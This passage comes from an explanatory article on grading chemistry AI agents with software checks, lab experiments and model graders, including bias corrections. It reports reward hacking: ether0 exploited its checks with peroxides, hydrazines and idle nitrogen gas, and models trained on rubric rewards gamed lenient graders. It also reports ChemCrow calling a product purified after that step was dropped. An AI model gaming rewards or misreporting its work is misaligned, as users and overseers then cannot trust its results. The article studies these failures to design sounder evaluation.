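The program next tests whether the reactions would happen, which the earlier checks don't cover. It gives each step's ingredients to a reaction predictor, a model trained on recorded reactions that returns the most likely product. If the predicted product differs from the one in the answer, the step fails.

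The final step should compare the target with the predicted product of the last reaction, rather than the product the answer names, because any answer can end with the right name, as plain GPT-4's route to Takemoto's catalyst did.

### The hydrogen bromide answers

ChemCrow gave its two products as SMILES strings, and both match the correct structures. Plain GPT-4 gave names, which are harder to check because each can be read in two ways.

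| Plain GPT-4's name | Bromine on the ethyl group | Bromine on the ring | Correct product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bromoethylcyclohexane | `CC(Br)C1CCCCC1` | `CCC1(Br)CCCCC1`, if the ethyl group is also at position 1 | `CCC1(Br)CCCCC1` |
| 2-bromoethylcyclohexane | `BrCCC1CCCCC1` | `CCC1CCCCC1Br` | `CC(Br)C1CCCCC1` |

Checking the atom balance reveals no errors. Ethylidenecyclohexane is C₈H₁₄, so adding hydrogen bromide gives C₈H₁₅Br, which is the formula of every structure in the table. Each reaction has only one step, so there is no sequence of steps to check.

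Only the structure comparison fails. If the bromine is on the ethyl group, which is the more natural reading, neither name gives the correct product. Placing it on the ring makes the first name correct but not the second.

A program without an answer key could still reject the second name, because neither reading puts the bromine on a carbon from the double bond. The first name is harder to reject, because the program has to predict which of those two carbons the bromine mainly bonds to. The predictor in ChemCrow's log predicted the right carbon both times.

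This procedure marks only the structures, so it gives plain GPT-4 no credit for correctly describing the bromine's position in words and doesn't penalise ChemCrow for its thin explanation. A chemist or a model grader would still have to mark the written explanations.

### Errors that pass the checks

Passing every check doesn't make a plan good, because each check covers a narrow question.

| Check | What it can miss |
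|---|---|
| Name to structure | A valid name for the wrong compound |
| Atom balance | A group in the wrong position |
| Sequence of steps | Impossible reactions that fit together on paper |
| Reaction predictor | Low yields, mixtures of products and missing conditions |
| Match with the target | A route that starts from a nearly finished product |

Selectivity is a problem even for a good predictor. Many reactions give a mixture, but the predictor usually returns one product, with no indication that the chemist may get only a little of it. It can also fill in conditions that the answer left out. In the boiling-point task, ChemCrow's predictor returned a product although the input lacked the catalyst the reaction needs.

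ChemCrow's atorvastatin route, which starts from a compound that is already nearly atorvastatin, could pass every check. A limit on the price of the starting materials, or on how closely they resemble the target, would catch some routes like this.

Quantities need a separate check, which is mostly arithmetic. In ur-whitelab's log of the DEET run, the planner's stated yield was 500 mg of product from 0.5 millimoles of 3-methylbenzoyl chloride. That much starting material can give at most 96 mg.

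Names that OPSIN can't convert are hard to score. Bran and colleagues found such names in plain GPT-4's Takemoto route. If the program counts every unconverted name as an error, it will fail correct plans that use common names or abbreviations. If it skips them, answers that describe their intermediates vaguely can go unchecked. A better option is to record a third result, "not checked", and send those steps to a chemist.

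### When the grader and the agent share a predictor

Bran and colleagues explain that ChemCrow's reaction predictor and route planner both use IBM's RXN4Chemistry service. Both tools rely on the same type of model, the Molecular Transformer, which treats a reaction as a translation from one set of SMILES strings to another. A grader that used this service to check ChemCrow's routes would largely be checking IBM's models against each other.

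In the boiling-point task, for example, a grader using the same predictor as ChemCrow would have marked ChemCrow's incomplete answer correct and might have failed plain GPT-4 for naming both products. This grader would have favoured ChemCrow, whereas EvaluatorGPT favoured plain GPT-4, both for reasons unrelated to the quality of the chemistry.

Using another company's predictor would help, but two predictors trained on the same patents may share the same gaps. A developer could measure the overlap by running both on reactions with known outcomes and counting how often they make the same mistake. If they nearly always fail on the same reactions, the second adds little.

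### Checkable rewards in ether0

FutureHouse used automatic checks on a much larger scale to train ether0, a language model that reasons about chemistry and answers with a structure or a reaction. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, describe 640,730 problems in 18 types of task. In most of the training, an answer received a reward of 1 if it passed the check for its task and 0 if it failed. These are some of the checks:

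| Task | Requirement for a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Convert a name to a structure | The structure matches |
| Predict a reaction | The main product matches exactly, including its three-dimensional arrangement |
| Identify a natural compound from its formula and source | A similarity score of at least 0.7 with the true structure |
| Change a molecule's solubility | A model predicts the requested change, and the molecule meets any other constraints |
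| Propose a one-step synthesis | Every ingredient is purchasable, and the Molecular Transformer predicts the target |

Some checks are stricter than others. A nearly correct answer can pass the similarity test, and the last two tasks, which make up about 29% of the problems, depend on another model's prediction. For those tasks, a high score partly means that ether0 has learned to produce answers that pass that model's check.

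The Molecular Transformer was right 64.1% of the time on FutureHouse's own reaction-prediction test, while ether0 reached 70% after about 46,000 training examples. If a grader's predictor accepted 64.1% of correct steps and its errors were independent, the grader would pass only about 7% of correct six-step routes. The real figure could be much higher for routine reactions, but a developer should measure the predictor's accuracy on the relevant kind of chemistry before using it to reject plans.

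Training also exposed loopholes in the checks. When a task required a certain number of oxygen atoms, the model could insert peroxides, which contain two linked oxygens and are often unstable. It could also add hydrazines, which contain two linked nitrogens, to increase predicted solubility. Narayanan and colleagues tried hand-written rules, machine-learning models and a standard score for drug-likeness, and found that all of them could be exploited in similar ways.

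To address this, the researchers compared each proposed molecule with molecules that chemists had already made. Their program breaks the proposal into its rings and small groups of neighbouring atoms, then checks that each piece appears in at least one known molecule. Even then, the model used nitro groups too often. These are common in real compounds but often undesirable in drugs, so the researchers added a bonus near the end of training for correct answers without them.

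The synthesis task also had loopholes. According to Latent Space's summary of an interview with Andrew White, who worked on both ChemCrow and ether0, the model began adding nitrogen gas, which is purchasable but takes no part in the reactions. Later it turned to trivial acid-base steps that move a single atom. White responded by building a large catalogue of purchasable compounds, and the published check requires every ingredient to be in it.

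All of these answers passed a check that looked reasonable when someone wrote it. The atorvastatin route suggests that an agent can produce a similar answer without any training against the check, so a grader of ordinary plans also needs protection against such answers.

### Numerical answers in ChemGraph

Automatic grading is simpler when the answer is a number. In *ChemGraph*, Pham, Tanikanti and Keçeli (2025) present an agent that runs molecular simulations to find, for example, a molecule's stable shape or the energy change of a reaction. They tested it on 260 questions in 13 tasks. For each question, they wrote a machine-readable reference answer with the tool calls an expert would make and the expected results.

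The project's public ChemGraph leaderboard uses 40 questions. It marks each answer right or wrong and accepts numbers within 5% of the reference. The results for some of the models are:

| Model | All 40 questions | Reaction energies (10 questions) | Vibrations from SMILES (2 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5% | 100% | 50% |
| o3 | 97.5% | 100% | 50% |
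| GPT-4o | 95% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 77.5% | 20% | 50% |

A fluent explanation can't raise these scores, but they only measure whether the agent ran the simulation properly, because the reference answer comes from a proper run of the simulation. If the simulation method is inaccurate for a molecule, the agent and the reference will both be wrong. This is the same circularity as with a shared reaction predictor, though it does less harm here because the user asked for the result of a calculation.

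A 5% tolerance is also much looser for some quantities than for others. In a standard quantum calculation, the total energy of a water molecule is about −200,000 kJ per mole. Five per cent of that is 10,000 kJ, roughly 20 times the energy needed to break one of the molecule's oxygen-hydrogen bonds. For a reaction with an energy change of −20 kJ per mole, the allowance is only 1 kJ. If the correct value is zero, as it is for the dipole moment of carbon dioxide, a percentage tolerance allows no error. A fixed allowance for each quantity, in its own units, would make more sense.

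Some of the zeros and near-zeros on the leaderboard probably have little to do with chemistry. No model got both vibration questions right, which may mean that one is very hard or that its reference answer is wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 7.5% in the latest run but averaged 71% over seven days, so something other than its ability probably changed. GPT-5 scored zero in every category, including the simple conversion of names to SMILES, and has no averages from earlier days. An automatic grader can easily record a crashed program as a wrong answer, so someone should check the logs behind surprising scores.

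### Model graders that use chemistry software

A model grader can also run the software itself. With access to OPSIN and RDKit, EvaluatorGPT could have drawn the products plain GPT-4 proposed and compared them with the description in the answer. The model could also judge explanations and practicality, which the fixed procedure can't do.

A model with access to a tool may not use it well. Pham and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes refused to call the name-conversion tool because it wrongly assumed that the tool couldn't handle systematic names. Qwen 2.5 14B usually called the right tool but often miscopied the result. A grader that made either error could report that it had checked a structure and still be wrong about it.

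Long checks made these problems worse. Calculating a reaction's energy took 9 to 12 tool calls, about as many as a grader might need to check a short synthesis route. Pham and colleagues compared a single agent with a team in which one model divided the work, others handled the parts, and another combined the results.

| Model and task | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, reaction enthalpy | 17% | 77% |
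| GPT-4o-mini, reaction free energy | 20% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, reaction enthalpy | 57% | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, reaction free energy | 80% | 97% |

Part of the gain probably came from giving each model less text to keep track of. A grader could work the same way, checking one reaction at a time and passing only the verdicts to the model that assigns the final mark. The strongest models on the leaderboard now get all ten reaction energies right even as single agents, so they may need this division of work less.

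For routine checks, it is safer to run the software on every answer, as Xie and colleagues did in their audit of ReTRACE's routes, than to let the grader decide when to use it.

Narayanan and colleagues used code and prediction models to check ether0's answers, and GPT-4.1 to check ether0's reasoning for typos, foreign characters and irrelevant text. They instructed GPT-4.1 to ignore the accuracy of scientific claims. GPT-4.1 missed some passages with foreign characters, fewer than 0.1% of the total, so the researchers added a simple text-matching program to catch them.

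### Laboratory tests of ChemCrow's syntheses

Carrying out the synthesis is the final check, because it doesn't depend on a predictor or a grader. ChemCrow planned syntheses of DEET and three thiourea catalysts, and IBM's RoboRXN platform ran them. Bran and colleagues report that all four gave the expected compounds.

Their evidence is a mass-spectrometer signal for each product. The instrument gives molecules an electric charge, usually by attaching a proton, and measures their mass-to-charge ratio. A proton adds about 1 to the mass. The last column below is the sum of the exact atomic masses plus the mass of a proton.

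| Product | Calculated value in the paper | Measured value | Exact value with a proton |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEET | 192 | 192.14 | 192.14 |
| Schreiner's catalyst | 501 | 501.02 | 501.03 |
| Ricci's catalyst | 421 | 421.08 | 421.08 |
| Takemoto's catalyst | 413 | 413.14 | 414.14 |

Three of the measurements fit very well. For Takemoto's catalyst, the paper gives 413 as the value with a proton, but both that number and the measured 413.14 match the molecule without one. The instrument would not normally detect that molecule because it has no charge. Most likely, someone reported the neutral mass by mistake. The molecule could also have lost an electron instead of gaining a proton, though that is unusual with this type of instrument. The original spectrum would show which explanation is right.

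Molecules with the same atoms in a different arrangement have the same mass, so even a perfect match at 192.14 can't distinguish DEET from the version with its methyl group at position 4. The choice of starting material makes DEET much more likely, but that is an inference from the plan. Nuclear magnetic resonance could confirm the arrangement directly.

Mirror-image forms also have identical masses, and the Takemoto procedure doesn't specify which form of the diamine the robot used. If the robot used an equal mixture of the two forms, half of the product would have the wrong handedness, but the measured mass would be the same. A separation technique that distinguishes mirror images would show the proportions.

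The signal doesn't establish purity either. For the three catalysts, the researchers diluted and filtered a sample of the reaction mixture without purifying the product. The result shows that the mixture contained something with the expected mass, but the mixture could also have contained leftover ingredients and by-products.

Mass spectrometry alone does not establish yield, because a small amount of a compound that picks up charge easily can give a strong signal. Bran and colleagues report no yields for the four syntheses, and the DEET yield was probably modest. The procedure uses 0.3 ml (about 2.9 millimoles) of diethylamine with 3.2 millimoles of 3-methylbenzoyl chloride. Forming each molecule of DEET consumes one molecule of diethylamine and releases hydrogen chloride, which ties up another. Since the procedure includes no other base, less than half of the 3-methylbenzoyl chloride could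 become DEET.

The same arithmetic shows mistakes in the published procedures. For Takemoto's catalyst, the paper lists 0.3 ml of a 1-molar solution as 3 millimoles, but that volume contains 0.3 millimoles. The paper makes the same tenfold error for the other ingredient and for both ingredients of Schreiner's catalyst. These are probably write-up errors, but a yield calculated from the stated amounts would be badly wrong.

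The experiment also tests the procedure the robot ran, which can differ from the answer a grader reads. In ur-whitelab's log for Takemoto's catalyst, the robot didn't recognise an ingredient, and a user typed an instruction to rename it and change its units. The program also increased the solvent to at least 15 ml, while ChemCrow's written plan called for 0.2 ml. In the DEET log, the program removed the purification step because the robot couldn't perform it, yet ChemCrow's final answer described the product as purified. A grader could catch that false statement by comparing the answer with the log.

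Bran and colleagues provide fuller evidence for a fifth compound, a new light-absorbing molecule that ChemCrow helped to select. They purified the product of each of its two synthesis steps and recorded nuclear magnetic resonance data as well as masses. They also measured its light absorption. The target was peak absorption at 369 nanometres, but the measured peak was at 336, a miss that checking the structure or synthesis could not have revealed. The 33-nanometre difference is close to the typical error of 37 for the model that made the prediction.

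## Using model grades for rankings and training

Software and experiments can't test everything in a chemistry agent's answers, so developers still depend on model grades for much of their evaluation. They often average the grades to decide which agent is better, or use them as a reward in training. A grader whose individual errors look tolerable can still rank the worse agent higher or train an agent to give worse answers.

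### A ranking in the wrong order

Suppose a model grader passes or fails two agents' answers to the same 200 chemistry tasks. Agent A writes tersely and is right on 70% of the tasks, while Agent B writes polished answers and is right on 50%. On A's answers, the grader has a sensitivity of 0.85 (the share of correct answers it passes) and a specificity of 0.90 (the share of wrong answers it fails). On B's answers, its sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity is 0.40, because the polish makes it more likely to pass both correct and wrong answers.

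| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 140 | 100 |
| Correct answers that pass | 119 | 95 |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 100 |
| Wrong answers that pass | 6 | 60 |
| Pass rate | 62.5% | 77.5% |

B ranks first by 15 points, although A is better by 20. Adding more tasks would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. The grader's accuracy is not unusually low, since it grades about 77% of the 400 answers correctly, which is close to GPT-4o's rate of agreement with experts in the materials science test by Cheung and colleagues.

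A developer who knows the grader's error rates can undo their effect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

true rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For A, this gives (0.625 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.525 / 0.75, or 70%. For B, it gives (0.775 + 0.40 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.40 − 1) = 0.175 / 0.35, or 50%. The denominator is the share of correct answers the grader passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. If the two shares were equal, the denominator would be zero and no correction would be possible.

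The grader's error rates have to be measured separately on each agent's own answers. Measuring them once on a mixture of both agents' answers would save chemists' time, but it can't correct the order, because the formula then subtracts the same number from both pass rates and divides both by the same number. In the table, the grader passes 214 of the 240 correct answers and fails 94 of the 160 wrong ones, so the pooled sensitivity is 0.892 and the pooled specificity is 0.588. With these figures, the formula gives 44% for A and 76% for B. The average of the two is right, at 60%, but B's false lead has doubled to about 31 points.

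In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found the same reversal in real data. He compared two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Two other models graded their responses.

| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead, in percentage points | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −11.5 |
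| One correction for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Separate corrections | −0.2 | −6.6 |

The separate corrections came closer to the true lead than the raw pass rates did, removing most of the error with Mistral Large as grader but less than a third of it with Gemma 4 31B. Their 95% confidence intervals were more than 90 points wide. On Gemma 3's answers, Mistral Large's sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.09, so the formula divided by a number close to zero. On mathematics questions, the graders' error rates did not clearly differ between the two models, but a shared correction still put Qwen 6 to 9 points ahead when the two models were almost equal.

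Separate corrections also need many expert grades. If chemists mark 100 of B's answers and find half of them correct, B's corrected success rate is uncertain by about 21 points either way, even with unlimited model grades. The chemists' 100 marks alone would give the rate to within about 10 points. Lee and colleagues calculated when corrected model grades are better than expert grades alone. For an agent that is right half the time and a grader whose sensitivity and specificity are equal, those two values must be above about 0.85. None of the seven graders they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark.

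### Prediction-powered inference

A more economical method treats each model grade as a prediction of the grade a chemist would give. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientific data in general. The developer takes the mean model grade on a large set of answers, then adds the mean gap between expert and model on a small random sample that both have graded:

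estimate = mean model grade + mean of (chemist's grade − model's grade)

For Agent B, the grader wrongly passes 30% of all answers and wrongly fails 2.5%, so the mean gap is −27.5 points and the estimate is 77.5 − 27.5 = 50%. For Agent A, the gap is +7.5 points and the estimate is 70%. The method doesn't use sensitivity or specificity, so it works equally well for marks from 1 to 10.

The uncertainty of the estimate depends on

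variance = (variance of the gap) / *n* + (variance of the model's grades) / *N*

where *n* is the number of answers that both have graded and *N* is the number that only the model has graded. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance on each side. With chemists alone, the variance would be that of their grades divided by *n*. Since *N* is usually large, the model grades help if the gap varies less than the chemists' grades do. A grader that is always exactly two points too generous is therefore as useful as a perfect one, because its gap never varies.

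Suppose each agent has answered 2,000 tasks and chemists grade a random 100 of its answers. The last two rows show how many chemist grades would give the same precision without the model.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of chemists' grades | 0.210 | 0.250 |
| Variance of the gap | 0.129 | 0.249 |
| Variance of model grades | 0.234 | 0.174 |
| Value of 100 chemist grades, basic method | 148 | 97 |
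| Value of 100 chemist grades, weighted method | 192 | 120 |

With the basic method, the grader saves 48 chemist grades for A, or more than a working week at an hour each. For B, using the grader is slightly worse than using no model grades. The weighted method, a later refinement called PPI++, multiplies the model's contribution by a number between 0 and 1 that it estimates from the data, so a poor grader has little effect on the result.

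Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for planning such a study. The chemists' *n* grades are worth about

*n* / (1 − *ρ*²(1 − *s*))

where *ρ* is the correlation between the model's and chemists' grades and *s* is the share of answers the chemists grade, here 5%. *ρ*² is 0.50 for Agent A and 0.18 for Agent B. Arawjo recommends at least 0.4, and below 0.2 advises against using the grader. He also suggests at least 30 expert grades for each system.

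Even a recent model can fall short of that. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people in 68% of about 55,000 chat comparisons. If both outcomes were equally common, and both kinds of error were too, *ρ*² would be about 0.13, and 100 human votes combined with the model's grades would be worth at most 116 human votes alone.

In the example with two agents, the weighted method puts A ahead by 20 points, give or take 11. The chemists' 200 grades alone would show the same lead, give or take 13. The model grades help modestly here, but the chemists' grades provide most of the protection against ranking the agents wrongly.

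These figures require chemists to grade a random sample of answers. If they grade only the answers that look doubtful, the gap on those answers won't match the gap on the rest. The developer must also not adjust the grader's prompt to fit the sampled answers, since the grader would then do better on them than on others. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of the method assume a fixed sampling plan, so a developer who chooses the next comparison from earlier results needs a different version.

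Correcting a pass rate with an old gap can also give the wrong result after an agent improves. Suppose an update makes B right on 80% of tasks, while the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. B's pass rate rises to 88%, and adding the old gap of −27.5 points gives 60.5%. Rogan and Gladen's formula still gives 80%. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula for this reason, but it depends on the grader's error rates staying the same, and an update that changes B's style could change them.

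Model grades still need correction when they agree closely with experts' grades. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point scores, the risk of finding a difference that didn't exist was highest when several common agreement measures were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often call almost perfect. One likely reason is that a grader with such high agreement has little random error, so even a small, consistent bias towards one system looks statistically significant.

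A bias can also hide a real difference. In a constructed example, Arawjo gave a grader a preference for long answers and had it compare two versions of a tool that writes feedback on practice job interviews. The grader's agreement with human grades was 0.83, but it found no difference between the versions, even though the one with shorter answers was 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale. Human grades for 15 answers from each version were enough to estimate the difference at 1.43 points.

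### Model grades as training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The noise tends to average out, but training can raise the score either by improving the answers or by exploiting the bias, which is called reward hacking.

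Agent A shows how strong the incentive to improve style rather than chemistry can be. If it adopted B's polished style without changing any chemistry, and the grader then treated its answers as it treats B's, its pass rate would rise from 62.5% to 84.5%. If it kept its terse style and got every task right, its pass rate would be 85%. Changing its style would therefore help almost as much as correcting every remaining error, and is probably much easier.

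The new, polished style would also weaken the incentive to improve the chemistry. Each extra percentage point of correct answers adds 0.75 percentage points to a terse agent's pass rate, but only 0.35 to a polished agent's.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on science and medical questions. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, with rubric scores from GPT-4o-mini. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, regraded its answers at regular intervals, but their grades were not used in training.

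Early in training on the science questions, all three stronger models rejected 63% of the rubric criteria that GPT-4o-mini, the training grader, had just started to mark as met. By the end, they rejected 75%. On the medical questions, the share rose from 39% to 65%. With a better training grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share in science stayed between 19% and 28% and did not rise.

The training grader's wrong passes fell into three groups of similar size. It gave credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, only implied the required content, or substituted a related idea. An example of the first would be passing a synthesis plan that names a catalyst but omits the amount when the rubric asks for both.

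The rubrics also had a problem that better grading did not solve. After the medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger models chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the original model's answer on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by about 1.1 points, while factual correctness fell by about 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, so adding material raised the score more than removing mistakes. The decline was smaller in science, but the trained model still won only 37.6% of the comparisons without a rubric.

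The final judges in this study were also language models, so they may miss some of the same problems as the training grader. But Mahmoud and colleagues compared the three judges with human experts on individual criteria and found agreement within the range seen between experts. They ran each training set-up only once, so the exact percentages could change in a repeat.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) saw a similar decline when they trained the newer Qwen3 8B on science rubrics. GPT-4o-mini again supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers to separate research questions. The score Claude gave peaked at 67.5% after about 200 training steps and fell to about 46% by step 600, while GPT-4o-mini's scores increasingly diverged from it. A constant bias in either grader could not have caused this fall, though Claude's errors might have changed as the answers did.

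To counter this, they left out a random part of each rubric at every step, so that no single criterion was always worth exploiting. With about half the criteria missing each time, the score still fell, but only to about 53%. Stopping near step 200 would have preserved much more of the gain. To know when to stop, a developer needs a second grader that isn't used in the reward, or regular checks by experts.

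### Rewards that software can check

When software can check the result, a developer can avoid rewarding the model for sounding right. *Adopting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Molecular Generation* (2026) bases rewards on RDKit tests of whether a proposed molecule is valid, scores at least 0.9 for drug-likeness, or is similar enough to a given molecule.

*BioMedGPT-Mol* (2025) rewards synthesis-planning answers in stages. An answer must first have the right format, then contain valid structures, and finally match a route the benchmark lists as feasible. An answer that fails one stage can't earn points from later ones, so good formatting can't make up for an invalid structure. As with any grading against reference answers, a good route that is missing from the list earns nothing at the last stage.

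Checkable rewards still need protection against shortcuts, as ether0's unstable molecules and idle ingredients showed. In *Logos* (2026), a model that designs molecules scores zero if it copies an example from its prompt. *A Scientific Reasoning Model for Organic Synthesis Procedure Generation* (2025) rewards laboratory procedures one action at a time. The model could learn to overuse the types of action that are easier to get right, so the researchers added two more rewards to discourage this and other reward hacking. Because the rules for these rewards are in the code, a chemist can at least inspect them and look for answers that satisfy them for the wrong reason.

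Partial checks may not fix a biased grader. In the example with Agents A and B, suppose software catches half of the wrong answers that the grader passes and never rejects a correct one. A's pass rate would then be 61% and B's 62.5%, so B would still rank first. The developer would still need chemists to measure the remaining errors for each agent.

### Matching the grader to the task

The choice of grader depends mainly on how much of the answer a program can check and whether a chemist can write down in advance what a correct answer must contain.

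| Chemistry task | Suitable grader |
|---|---|
| Converting names to structures, or counting atoms | Software |
| Predicting a product with one accepted structure | Software that compares the answer with a reference |
| Calculating a property | A program with a tolerance in the property's own units |
| Explaining a mechanism | A model with a reference answer and specific criteria, corrected with a random sample of chemists' grades |
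| Planning a synthesis | Software for structures and atom balance, then chemists, or a model corrected with their grades |
| Predicting yield or choosing a catalyst | Experiments, or unpublished results of earlier ones |
| Proposing a new catalyst or drug | Chemists for a first selection, then experiments |

For a set as small as ChemCrow's 14 tasks, chemists should grade every answer. Correcting a model's grades takes at least as many expert grades as such a study would produce for each agent, so hardly any answers would be left for the model alone to grade. Model grades become useful when an agent has hundreds or thousands of answers, or when a developer wants to test many versions of it.

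### What to report about a grader

Fiedler and Arawjo both provide checklists for papers that use model graders. Adapted to chemistry agents, the most important items are:

- the grader's exact version, settings and prompt, including any reference answer, rubric or rival answer it received
- its sensitivity and specificity for each agent separately, or *ρ*² for numerical marks, with confidence intervals
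- how many answers chemists graded, how the researchers selected them, and how far the chemists agreed
- whether anyone adjusted the grader's prompt using those same answers
- the raw and corrected results, with intervals that include the uncertainty from the chemists' sample
- for a trained model, its scores from a grader or experts that had no part in the reward

If the grader's sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, or differ greatly between agents, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the correction with the most favourable result.

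It also helps to show whether the ranking stays the same with a different grader. When Nagl and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.4-mini as their main grader of German legal answers, they regraded every answer, and their conclusions about the different classes of model did not change. They also ran the new grader three times on a smaller set and compared it with five other graders.

Researchers should also publish the answers exactly as the grader received them, along with its marks and comments. That would have removed the doubt about which of plain GPT-4's answers EvaluatorGPT marked in three of the ChemCrow notebooks.
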